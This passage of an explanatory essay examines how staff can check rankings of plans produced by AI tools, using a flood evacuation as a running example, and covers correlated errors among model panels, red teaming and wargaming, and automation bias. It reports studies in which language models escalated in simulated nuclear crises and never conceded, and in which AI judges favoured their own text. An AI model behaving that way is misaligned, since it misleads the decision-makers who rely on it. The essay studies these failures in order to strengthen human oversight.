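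This number measures how much information the panel has lost, but not how often it is right. Suppose five models choose between two plans, and each picks the worse one 20% of the time. If their errors were independent, all five would be wrong together about once in 3,000 problems. Now suppose half of each model's errors come from a shared source, such as an outdated traffic record, that misleads all five on 10% of problems. Each model is still wrong 20% of the time, but when all five agree, they are now wrong 17% of the time, so their shared answer is only slightly more reliable than one model's.

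Real models do share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) suggests reasons models become alike, including overlapping web data, similar training objectives and similar fine-tuning (the later training that shapes a model's behaviour).

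Several studies from 2026 have measured the correlation directly. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) mainly tested whether models could tell if one sentence follows from another. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel to check labels for online shopping, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts on 568 questions. The last figure in the table comes from applying the formula to the forecasters' average correlation.

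| Source | Panel | Error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 open models, each with 2 prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 of 10 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 of 3 |
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 of 9 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 judge configurations | 0.36 | 2.6 of 21 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini | 0.77 | 1.2 of 3 |

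Of these tasks, forecasting is the closest to estimating each plan's outcome, and it has the highest correlation. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. But none of the studies tested rankings of plans, so a reviewer can't simply copy a value of r from the table. Measuring r requires problems with known answers, such as past evacuations with recorded durations.

Agreement among models is still some evidence that an answer is right. In Kohli's main test, unanimous answers were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with 37% for answers with any dissent, though 9.1% is far more than the 0.02% expected from independent judges. Some of the answers counted as wrong may be defensible, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as correct and many of the questions were ambiguous.

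But agreement can't turn a weight into a priority, because all five models may have learned the same weight on speed from similar text.

### Agreeing on a plan that can't work

Models can also agree on the name of the best option but propose a version that breaks the rules. Barbieri, Vargas and Ferraz (2026), in *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions*, therefore scored investment advice separately on three measures. Validity is the share of runs that break no rule, such as spending more cash than the client has. Stability is the average overlap between the investments chosen in different runs. Agreement is the average share of investments chosen by a baseline adviser (a fixed computer program) that the tested adviser also picked.

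They first tested five simple programs, most of which had a deliberate flaw, on 120 scenarios with five runs each.

| Test program | Validity | Stability | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rules | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Splits orders | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Keeps changing its choices | 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| Cites unsupported facts | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Overspends | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.68 |

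The program that agreed most with the baseline was valid in only 58% of its runs. In one scenario, an adviser has $900 to invest and pays a fee of $2.50 for each $1,000 or part of $1,000 in an order. Splitting the money into two orders of $450 doubles the fee, but a test that compares only the names of the investments wouldn't detect this. The table shows that high agreement can hide invalid advice, but not how often it does so in practice, because Barbieri and colleagues built the flaws in.

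On 24 hard scenarios with a plain prompt, GPT-5.5 gave valid advice in 60% of runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 53%. GPT-5.5's failures were all arithmetic errors, while Opus 4.8 often gave no amounts. Stating the rules in words hardly helped, but supplying the fee calculations raised the rates of valid advice to 100% and 99%, respectively.

The same could happen with the flood plans. Five models might all recommend evacuating tonight, with schedules that need 45 buses when the county owns 40. A reviewer should check such limits with an ordinary program before counting the models' votes, and should also use that program for the arithmetic.

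### Finding the cause of a split

If three models rank plan A first and two rank plan B first, the reviewer can look for the cause by removing possible differences one at a time.

The reviewer first gives every model the same table of scores, such as 90 for plan A's speed, and asks for new rankings. If the split disappears, the models had disagreed about the facts. If it remains, the reviewer adds the declared weights and tells the models to use only those. The correct order can then be calculated, so any model that still puts plan B first has made a mistake or ignored the instruction. If the models agree only after they receive the weights, they had probably been applying different priorities. As before, each step needs several runs.

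When models disagree about a fact, the staff also need to check whether the documents settle it. Suppose one model estimated 4 hours for plan A and another estimated 8. If the documents contain a recent survey and one model misread it, the disagreement is a plain error, and the staff can correct the figure and rerun the tool. If the documents have no recent record of the route, the evidence is thin. Asking a sixth model won't add any, but someone can drive the route to check the estimates.

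When models disagree because their priorities differ, the staff can show the mayor what each group of models traded away, or estimate each model's weights by experiment, as Chupilkin did for 20 models judging war. Such a split can be useful. Denzel's staff used competing accounts of their command's purpose to find a choice that the commander had to make.

A model's plan may also differ from the others because it includes something relevant that they missed. Barbieri and colleagues report agreement but don't reward it, since a departure from the baseline can be either a new idea or an error. The reviewer has to read the plan to find out which it is.

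### Average, vote or show the split

Different ways of combining the models' answers can pick different plans. Suppose three models produce these totals:

| Model | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 | 72 | 60 |
| 2 | 74 | 72 | 60 |
| 3 | 50 | 72 | 60 |
| Average | 66 | 72 | 60 |

Plan A wins a vote by two to one, but plan B has the highest average. The vote ignores how badly plan A does in model 3, while plan B leads on the average only because of that model's result. Whichever formula the staff use, they need to find out where the 50 came from. If model 3 included a flood warning that the others missed, the staff should give the warning to all the models and rerun them. If it misread a travel time, they should correct the 50.

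Averaging makes most sense when models estimate the same quantity in the same unit, such as hours to clear the town. It makes less sense for total scores, because a model that spreads its scores widely has more influence than one that keeps them close together. Ranks avoid this problem but don't show how far apart the options scored. *Vote-processing rules for combining control recommendations from multiple models* compared several voting rules on two disease outbreaks, and every rule chose the same measures as ranking by the average projection. Adding noisy models changed little, but adding biased ones made the choice less robust. Errors that language models share act more like bias than noise, because combining the models doesn't cancel them out.

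A panel can also do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but this is weak evidence of the group's knowledge, because on any test with four options per question, 15 random guessers would include the right answer about 99% of the time. Kohli tried better ways of weighting the votes, and the methods that worked reliably recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that the panel lost through shared errors. However, the panel in *SynthAVE* beat every one of its members. Nobody can identify the best member without known answers, so a town that has none may still prefer a panel.

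Choosing more varied models does not always make the majority more accurate. Hossain and colleagues added five weaker open models to six leading ones, which doubled the effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. On that dataset, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. On a second dataset, where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed panel did better (71.3% against 68.0%).

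Lockfisch and colleagues recommend automating only the cases on which models agree and sending the rest to experts. This catches answers that depend on the choice of model, but not mistakes that all the models share. An office that adopts this rule should also send experts a random sample of the unanimous cases.

For a single decision such as the flood, the staff can show the mayor how the models split and why. They can tell her that three models ranked plan A first, while the other two ranked plan B first because they predicted that the valley road would flood before midnight. This gives her a prediction to check, which a combined score of 60% for plan A would not.

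## What can a wargaming red team find that calculation misses?

In that example, two of the five models predicted that the valley road would flood. If all five had missed it, they would have agreed on plan A. A sensitivity analysis wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because it only varies the weights and scores already written down. Every run gives a missing criterion zero weight and leaves out events that nobody thought of.

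People can look for such gaps by acting out the plan while others try to make it fail, as military staffs do in planning wargames. The group that attacks the plan is a red team, which may play the enemy, question the plan's assumptions, or both.

### One turn of a game

A planning wargame proceeds in turns, each covering one task, event or stretch of time. In Marine Corps University's *5-32 WG Process*, the planners first describe what their own forces do. Other players then react for the enemy and the local population, and the planners answer with a counteraction. The planners move twice because the aim is to improve their own plan. A recorder notes each move, its timing, the equipment it needs and civilian reactions on a form shown in the university's *5-28 WG Worksheet*.

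In a wargame, an adjudicator decides what each move achieves. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) traces the methods of adjudication back to the 1820s, when players of early wargames settled moves with tables and dice. By the 1870s, many umpires used their own judgment instead because the rules were too slow. Modern handbooks describe rigid adjudication (by rules), free adjudication (by judgment), and a semi-rigid method in which the adjudicator may change the result the rules give.

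Suppose the flood staff play plan A, while a red team plays the river, the roads and the residents.

| Move | What happens |
|---|---|
| Action | At 9 p.m., all 40 buses start carrying people out along the valley road |
| Reaction | At 1 a.m., water covers the lowest stretch of the road. Half the buses are on the far side, and stranded drivers abandon their cars |
| Counteraction | The staff call out the rescue boats and learn that the boat crews are driving the buses |

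The staff's lists of buses, boats and crews were all correct, but nobody had noticed that the same names appeared twice, and varying the weights would not have revealed it.

The staff then rescore plan A for a night when the road fails. Its score for lives protected falls from 80 to 40 and its speed from 90 to 50, which brings its total to 42. The earlier regret table used the same total, but in that case someone had already thought that the road might fail.

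### Testing the order as well as the plan

Most planning wargames are meant to improve plans. The Marine Corps Association's *What if…?* explains that planners use the results to refine each plan before the commander compares the plans. A reviewer who wants to test the ranking needs to wargame the second-ranked plan as well as the first, against an opponent with the same aims and resources in both games.

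| Plan | Lives, road fails | Speed, road fails | Affordability | Total, road open | Total, road fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 | 30 | 74 | 42 |
| B | 75 | 35 | 60 | 68 | 56 |
| C | 50 | 60 | 90 | 62 | 62 |

Plan B does better than plan A because its first stage clears the riverside streets before dark, but it still loses 12 points when the road fails. If the staff had played only plan A, they would have compared its score of 42 with plan B's untested score of 68 and thought the gap was 26 points instead of 14. Playing only the favourite can also skew the comparison in plan A's favour. If the staff fix plan A's crew problem during the game, they improve plan A without having looked for improvements to plan B.

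The red team can also exploit whatever the tool weights least. The Swedish battalion program gives little weight to its own side's losses, so an enemy who knew this could offer a few weak platoons as bait. The program's own simulations can't reveal this weakness because the simulated enemy follows fixed routes.

In the flood example, affordability has the lowest weight, and plan A spends most of the emergency budget in one night. A red team could simulate the river peaking twice, first below the forecast, so that everyone comes home, and then higher three days later, when the town can't pay for buses to evacuate them again. The spending on the first night now puts lives at risk. The weighted sum can't show this, because it scores money and lives separately and trades them off at a fixed rate.

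A red team can question sources in the same way. The removal test showed that plan A loses without the records of past floods. The red team can ask how many of the recorded evacuations took place at night. If none did, the staff have a reason to trust the records less, which the removal test alone could not give them.

A red team can also look for a goal that the criteria leave out. The *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021), a British military guide, recommends restating a problem in several ways, including in reverse. For the flood, the reverse question might be how the town could carry out plan A perfectly and still regret it. One answer is that the flood never comes and the town has moved frail patients unnecessarily. None of the three criteria covers how easily the town could stop a plan halfway.

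If the staff add this criterion and give plan A 20 and plan B 80 on it, the two plans tie when its weight w satisfies

74 × (1 − w) + 20 × w = 68 × (1 − w) + 80 × w

The solution is w = 6 / 66, or about 0.09. A criterion with less than half the weight of affordability can therefore erase plan A's lead, even if plan A passed every test of the original three weights.

A wargame can itself rest on a false assumption. In *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, Gerber (2026) therefore separates wargames, which test a plan against an enemy's moves, from red teaming, which tests the assumptions behind the plan. If everyone in the flood game wrongly assumes that residents will leave when told to, replaying the game won't expose the mistake.

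Gerber served on the red team of U.S. Central Command in 2012 and 2013. The command's plans then assumed that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban after the international mission ended and that Bashar al-Assad would soon fall. The red team challenged both assumptions. The Afghan government collapsed in 2021, and Assad stayed in power until December 2024. The planners had acknowledged the alternatives, but they had no process for turning them into formal plans and no duty to show them to the decision-makers. A member of the red team chose these two cases, so they don't show how often the team's warnings were wrong.

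### Does organised dissent improve decisions?

Experiments give some support to devil's advocacy, a simpler form of red teaming in which someone is assigned to argue against the favoured option. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, which found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who weren't. Valacich and Schwenk report in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that past research also favoured dialectical inquiry, in which a group debates a plan against a counter-plan, over expert advice without conflict. A later dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, drew on a random sample of more than 2,000 studies and rated the quality of the evidence for devil's advocacy as moderate to strong, though this rating doesn't measure how much decisions improved.

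Artner, Girven and Bruce are more doubtful in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*. They cite studies in which a devil's advocate didn't necessarily make people re-examine their assumptions, and sometimes made them more confident in the option they already preferred. Both findings can be true if devil's advocacy helps on average but some groups treat it as a formality and conclude that their plan has passed a test.

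It is also unclear how far the results apply to professionals. Artner and colleagues describe a 2004 experiment in which another technique, the systematic comparison of competing hypotheses, reduced confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) only among participants with no professional background in intelligence. Their pilot study found that intelligence reports using such techniques covered a wider range of outcomes, but analysts chose when to use them and may have done so for subjects that already had more possible outcomes. None of these studies measured how much a red team improves a ranked plan.

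Genuine disagreement may work better than an assigned role. De Dreu and Weingart cite research in which teams decided better when their members had disagreed before the discussion began, though the benefit broke down quickly as conflict became more intense. So the flood staff should look for someone who really prefers plan B. *Maximize Your Returns*, from the Army War College, recommends drawing red teams from across an organisation, including reservists, sergeants and civilians, instead of only from intelligence staff. A bus driver would probably have spotted the crew problem at once, but he would have needed a chance to speak. To give everyone that chance, the *Red Teaming Handbook* recommends that everyone speak once before anyone speaks twice, and that senior people speak last.

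### Software as the opponent

Playing every plan several times takes many people, but software can replace some of them. An early tool, described in *AI-enabled wargaming in the military decision making process* (2020), repeatedly changed a plan and ran a combat simulation to see whether the change helped. To save time, it considered only changes that fitted military doctrine, so it could not find good ideas outside doctrine.

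Chance, Pender and colleagues, in *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*, trained an opponent by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from rewards. After 17,587 practice games of a simulated air attack, it won 91% of the time against a stronger force. Such an opponent is useful for finding attacks the planners overlooked, but its rewards are another set of weights. In the air scenario, a unit earned 1 point for destroying an enemy unit, and each surviving unit earned 1 point for winning the campaign. An enemy who wanted to delay, or to save its aircraft for later, might act quite differently.

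In a second scenario, the opponent learned to defend a coast against an attacker who always followed the same plan. A staff using this method to compare two plans would have to retrain the opponent for the second. Otherwise the second plan would face an enemy prepared for a different attack and might look better than it is.

Language models can play an opponent without such training. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) reports on plans for U.S. Marines and other service members to play against an AI-controlled adversary in games with drone swarms and carrier strike groups. These plans do not establish whether such an opponent resembles a human one.

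In a 2024 comparison that *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) summarises, language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China, and they adjusted little to the kind of opponent they faced. *AI Arms and Influence* put newer models in charge of rival states in a nuclear crisis. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), threats in those games provoked escalation more often than they made the other side yield. Models under pressure sometimes reduced their violence, but they never made a concession or withdrew.

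A simulated opponent that never backs down could distort a ranking. If one plan works by persuading the enemy to back down and another by destroying its forces, the first will fail every time against this opponent. The staff might then drop a good plan because of how the software plays the enemy.

Nobody has a settled explanation for this tendency to escalate. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a game in which AI players led two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute, and they argue that researchers still need to find the cause. In *War Games and the Limits of AI for Airmen*, Schneider and McSpadden (2026) discuss why models tend to escalate once the stakes become open-ended.

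The language of a prompt can change what a model recommends. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the last move of a fictional crisis. The first nine rounds were fixed, so only the language varied. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. The launch rates are hard to interpret because, under the rules, a launch won the game and the other side couldn't retaliate. The difference between languages is more informative because the rules were the same in both. A staff that uses a model to play the enemy should therefore vary the prompt and its language before concluding that the real enemy would do what the model did.

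### Software as the referee

Simulations can settle some moves by calculation. Johns Hopkins APL's *GenWar Sim* combines language models with AFSIM, a detailed military simulation. Users describe what they want to try in ordinary language, and the simulation calculates the outcome from physics. This works well for questions such as whether a missile can reach a ship, but is less helpful for predicting how people behave. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) cites research that few combat models have ever been adequately validated unless they were based on physics. In the flood, a simulation could estimate when water will cover the road, but probably not how many residents will turn their cars around.

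A language model can adjudicate moves that physics can't settle. Epstein tested this on 378 player actions from nine games. Each player stated the odds that an action would succeed, the adjudicator turned those odds into a target number, and a roll of a 20-sided die decided the outcome. Epstein then kept the actions and dice rolls fixed and asked AI judges to rule again, so that only the rulings could change an outcome. The table shows how often a judge contradicted its own earlier result.

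| Judge | Judge adjusts the rulebook's target | Judge sets the target alone |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

A judge that starts from a written rule will naturally vary less, but it is useful to know by how much. With free rulings, about one action in seven switched between success and failure when the same model judged it again. A panel of four AI judges changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but most of the changes cancelled out, so the number of successes rose by only 8.

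A check of the overall success rate would therefore have missed most of the changes. These changes matter for a ranking because plans depend on particular actions. If plan A needs the boats to arrive and plan B doesn't, one changed ruling about boats can reverse their order. Staff can have the AI judge rule several times on the few actions that separate the top two plans. Agreement among these rulings would only show that the judge is consistent. Epstein didn't measure which rulings were right.

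### A red team with the planner's blind spots

If the model that wrote the plans is also asked to attack them, it may overlook the same things both times, because it has learned from the same training data and read the same documents. The correlated errors of model panels suggest this. The model will still usually produce a list of objections, and some may be good.

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe an exercise at the U.S. Army War College in July 2025. Students wrote policy proposals in response to a Chinese cyberattack, using Scale AI's Donovan, which ran on GPT-4o. The person who ran the exercise noticed that neither the scenario, the students, nor the model had mentioned Taiwan.

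Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that the design of such models prevents them from reasoning about unprecedented situations. One exercise with a 2024 model is too little to support that. Taiwan is also a poor example of something unprecedented, since the model's training data must have included a great deal about it. A simpler explanation is that the model answered the question it was given, which left Taiwan out. A human or software red team has the same problem if it works from the planners' question and documents.

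It also matters when the red team reads the tool's reasoning. In a second game that month, a team asked Donovan for a plan and got one that ignored resource limits. The players needed thirty minutes to see the flaw, and even then one of them said, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, but the remedy takes little effort. Red team members can write down how they expect a plan to fail before they read the tool's reasons for recommending it.

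Staff can also test an AI red team by planting a flaw, such as giving it a copy of plan A that needs 45 buses when the county owns 40, or removing the only report that mentions the low stretch of road. If it misses the planted flaw, its failure to find problems in the real plan is weak evidence that the plan is sound. Using another developer's model may help, but a person who knows the valley will probably add more. The model that wrote the plans shouldn't adjudicate the game either, because research that Epstein cites found that AI judges tend to favour their own text.

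### What one game can prove

Ellison and Shepherd (2025), in *Might wargaming be another instance where “Anything you can do, AI can do better”?*, argue that success in a game can't show whether a decision was sound, because chance affects the result and players with different experience would have made different decisions. They are right about probabilities. If the road fails in the only game the staff play, they still don't know how likely that failure was.

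But one game is enough to show that something can happen, if the ruling was realistic. An engineer can compare the height of the road with the river forecast. If the road can flood before the buses are clear, the staff can apply the 30% threshold calculated earlier, above which plan A is no longer the best choice on average.

Staff should also count the rulings a conclusion depends on. Epstein found that one published result from the exercise depended on only 15 rulings, and most of the AI adjudicators changed how often that result appeared.

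The rules of a game also contain weights. In the rulebook Epstein used, each advantage that a player listed for an action added 1 to the die roll, and each drawback subtracted 1, up to a limit of 3. One point on a 20-sided die is worth 5 percentage points, so a player who thought of three arguments and no drawbacks could raise a 60% chance to 75%. Players estimated an average chance of success of 58.5%, which these bonuses and others for resources raised to 74.3%. If the staff know plan A best, they will think of more arguments for it, and it will do better for a reason unrelated to the flood. Swapping the players between plans would reveal this.

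The hardest problem may be that a memorable game can distort people's judgment. A mayor who has watched forty simulated buses drive into rising water may be swayed more by that image than by years of traffic records. The *Red Teaming Handbook* warns against fixating on one striking event, as Israel's leaders did with a hostage crisis in Austria shortly before the Yom Kippur War of 1973. Artner and colleagues also cite two experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which imagining scenarios made people's predictions less accurate.

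One safeguard is to write down the estimates before the game. Suppose the engineer puts the chance of the road failing at 10%, and afterwards the mayor talks as if it were 35%, which is enough to move her from plan A to plan B. If the game turned up a fact the engineer hadn't known, such as a dip in the road, he should revise his estimate. If it turned up only a frightening story, the estimate should stay at 10%.

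### What a game may change in the ranking

| Finding in the game | What it may change | Who has to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Water can cover the road by 1 a.m. | The scores for a night on which the road fails | Engineer |
| The boat crews are also the bus drivers | Plan A itself, which the staff then rescore | Rescue service |
| All past evacuations took place by day | The data weight of the past records | Traffic engineer |
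| No criterion covers stopping halfway | The list of criteria and their weights | Mayor |
| Plan B got more people out in one game | Nothing by itself | – |

The mayor may also want to change her weights after a game, and she is entitled to, since she may not have understood what she was giving up for a point of speed until she saw it played out. But the wording of the question can influence her answer. The *Red Teaming Handbook* notes that people tend to take fewer risks when they hear how many lives an option would save, and more when they hear how many it would lose. The staff can ask her both ways, and treat the new weights as her priorities if her answers agree.

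Findings that don't change the ranking still belong in the record. Since a rule change in 2015, U.S. intelligence agencies have had to name their core assumptions, present credible alternatives and document why they set those alternatives aside. Gerber proposes the same for military planners. For the flood, the record could state the engineer's estimate of a 10% chance that the road fails, and that plan A stays ahead as long as that chance is below 30%. If the forecast worsens at midnight, the officer on duty then knows to check the chance of the road failing.

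## Can reviewers use these checks under time pressure?

The officer on duty at midnight may have ten minutes to check a ranking before the buses have to leave, which is enough time for some of the earlier arithmetic. But she has already seen plan A at the top of the screen, which is a harder problem because people judge evidence differently once they know what a machine recommends.

### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

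Automation bias means relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion means rejecting its good advice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested both on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. They usually then got a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The estimated chance of switching after an AI suggestion was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those with middling knowledge, and 16% for those who knew most. A little knowledge of AI may therefore lead people to trust it too much. But the suggestions were right or wrong at random, so these figures measure how much people relied on the AI, not how often it misled them.

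Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated civilians from the first survey. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time and the civilians 18%, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested, but that description made little difference to the civilians. Military training may explain the difference, but the study can't prove it.

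Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. This figure is doubtful because it seems to be a share of all the easy rounds with AI advice, including those in which a person's first answer already matched the correct advice and there was nothing to reject.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut accuracy from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. A planning staff whose tool has done well in ten exercises is in much the same position.

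Time pressure can make the mistakes worse. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. About 7% of the time, they abandoned a correct first estimate after seeing wrong advice. A time limit didn't make this more frequent, but it made the errors larger. Higher stakes may not prevent such mistakes. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more to lose took longer to decide but tended to accept more wrong advice.

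### Explanations that make wrong advice convincing

One remedy is to have the tool explain its ranking. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They had 101 U.S. radiologists each diagnose 20 cases. One group got a single diagnosis from GPT-4, a second got a ranked list of five with a short reason for each, a third got one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, and a control group had no AI.

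When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists with the ranked list still gave that diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the reasons were sound. With a single diagnosis, the figure was 25% to 31%. This is surprising because doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy the most, by 12 percentage points over no AI. But GPT-4 was also right more often in that format (80% of cases, compared with 65% for the top of the list). When all the formats were equally right or wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage.

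*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions. Explanations increased their reliance on the model's answers, whether correct or incorrect. Links to sources reduced reliance on incorrect answers, as did explanations that contradicted themselves.

Richer displays can have a similar effect. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right 75% of the time. Going from the simplest display to the richest raised agreement with correct advice from 67.8% to 77.4%, but cut the share of wrong advice that people overrode from 43.8% to 35.4%. Overall accuracy therefore improved from about 62% to 67%, but a reviewer's job is to catch the tool's errors, and people caught fewer of them with the richer display. The midnight officer would probably learn more from the date of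 the road survey than from a paragraph on why plan A is best.

### Deciding before seeing the ranking

Another remedy is to make reviewers choose a plan before they see the tool's choice. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 35 clinicians whether injured patients in simulated emergencies needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. The AI's recommendation appeared only at the end of each case, when many had already answered. When the recommendation was wrong, clinicians kept 29 correct answers and changed only 2 to wrong ones. When it was right, they corrected 15 wrong answers but kept 51.

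So people who have already committed to an answer resist both good and bad advice. Mastrianni and colleagues cite earlier experiments that found the same pattern, and one in which people under time pressure answered faster, and about as accurately, when they saw the advice first. The clinicians still did better with information and a recommendation than with no AI, but information alone did not help significantly. One surgeon who distrusted the recommendations objected that "many of these decisions are based on values and not data", which is also true of the flood weights.

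Reviewers can avoid defending a favourite plan if they commit to factual estimates rather than to a plan. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at questions on which an AI had low confidence. People who saw its top two answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. People who answered smaller sub-questions without seeing the AI's answers showed less sign of over-reliance. For the flood, the engineer could write down how long the evacuation would take before he sees plan A's speed score. If he writes 8 hours and the score implies 4, the staff can check why the two differ.

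The approval form also needs a "too close to call" option. In the five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers, even though the advice was usually wrong. Rewarding accuracy only partly restored them. An officer who chooses "too close to call" should add the question that would decide between the plans, such as whether the mayor would accept plan A's higher cost.

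### Can a trained user make up for what the tool left out?

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that military tools "structure the decision space before the human enters it". A commander formally authorises a strike, but software has already selected the targets and options, and the commander may have no time to verify them independently. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to name one accountable person for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets or recommendations of lethal force. They also call for human review of every target at every stage, legal reviews of the tools, and readable logs of the AI's reasoning.

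CSET thinks commanders can use these tools effectively, within limits. It advises them to ask whether the situation resembles the one the tool was built for, whether the data support its conclusions, and how its users are likely to err. It also says commanders should decide when and where to use the tool, and operators should train on it, with examinations for those involved in lethal operations. Units should renew their certification regularly and appoint an officer to record failures. In later case studies, CSET adds that such tools could save time and staff while maintaining human judgement.

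The two sides agree on a lot, including training, testing and the danger of automation bias. They differ mainly on whether a competent user can make up for choices the software has already made. The West Point results give CSET some support, since the cadets followed wrong advice less often, but training can't help a commander notice a plan the software never showed.

A staff officer who drafts plans for a colonel also decides which ones the colonel sees, but the colonel can ask what the officer left out. A reviewer can check what an AI tool left out only if the tool keeps its rejected plans. Logs of the AI's reasoning are a weaker remedy, because they may not show what determined the ranking.

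### Tools that do not rank

A designer can also leave out the recommendation. Tim Miller proposed this approach, which he calls evaluative AI, in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The tool may filter out unlikely options, but the user decides which of the others to examine, and the tool supplies evidence for and against each. For plan A, it might report that the evacuation takes 4 hours, that this estimate relies on daytime records, and that the plan uses most of the emergency budget. It would do the same for plans B and C and leave the ranking to the mayor.

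Experiments have produced mixed results on whether it helps to show people evidence for every option instead of a recommendation. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) had 302 people sort houses into three price bands. When the model was wrong, people who saw its recommendation agreed with it 74% of the time, compared with 53% for people who saw evidence on all three bands and no recommendation. When the model was right, the evidence-only group disagreed with it more often (24% versus 18%). They took no longer to do the task.

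In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) found no such benefit. His 375 participants estimated whether people earned more than the median income. Those with the evaluative tool did no better than those without AI. They took 52 seconds per case, compared with 41 for people who saw only a recommendation, and only 63% opened the evidence in every round.

The AI's accuracy may explain part of the difference. Le and colleagues chose houses so that the model was right half the time, whereas Kornowicz's model was right on 75% of his cases. In Le's experiment, hiding the recommendation reduced agreement with wrong answers by about 21 percentage points and with right answers by about 7. If those rates held elsewhere, hiding it would do more harm than good once the model was right more than 21 / (21 + 7) = 75% of the time. The real threshold is probably lower,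 because a person who rejects a wrong price band may still pick another wrong one.

Average accuracy can also hide a change in how people decide. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Accuracy was about the same with and without AI recommendations, but people who saw one needed less evidence to say yes. The analysis separates a person's ability to tell the cases apart, d′, from the threshold for saying yes, c:

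d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H and F are the shares of sound and unsound plans that a reviewer approves, and Z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. Suppose one reviewer approves 80% of sound plans and 20% of unsound ones, and another approves 90% and 35%. Both have a d′ of about 1.7, but c is 0 for the first and −0.45 for the second, who approves nearly twice as many unsound plans. In the experiment, a recommendation lowered c by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. The design without a recommendation had no significant effect on c, but it took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for a recommendation alone. That difference adds about a minute to a review of three plans and more than an hour and a half to a review of 300.

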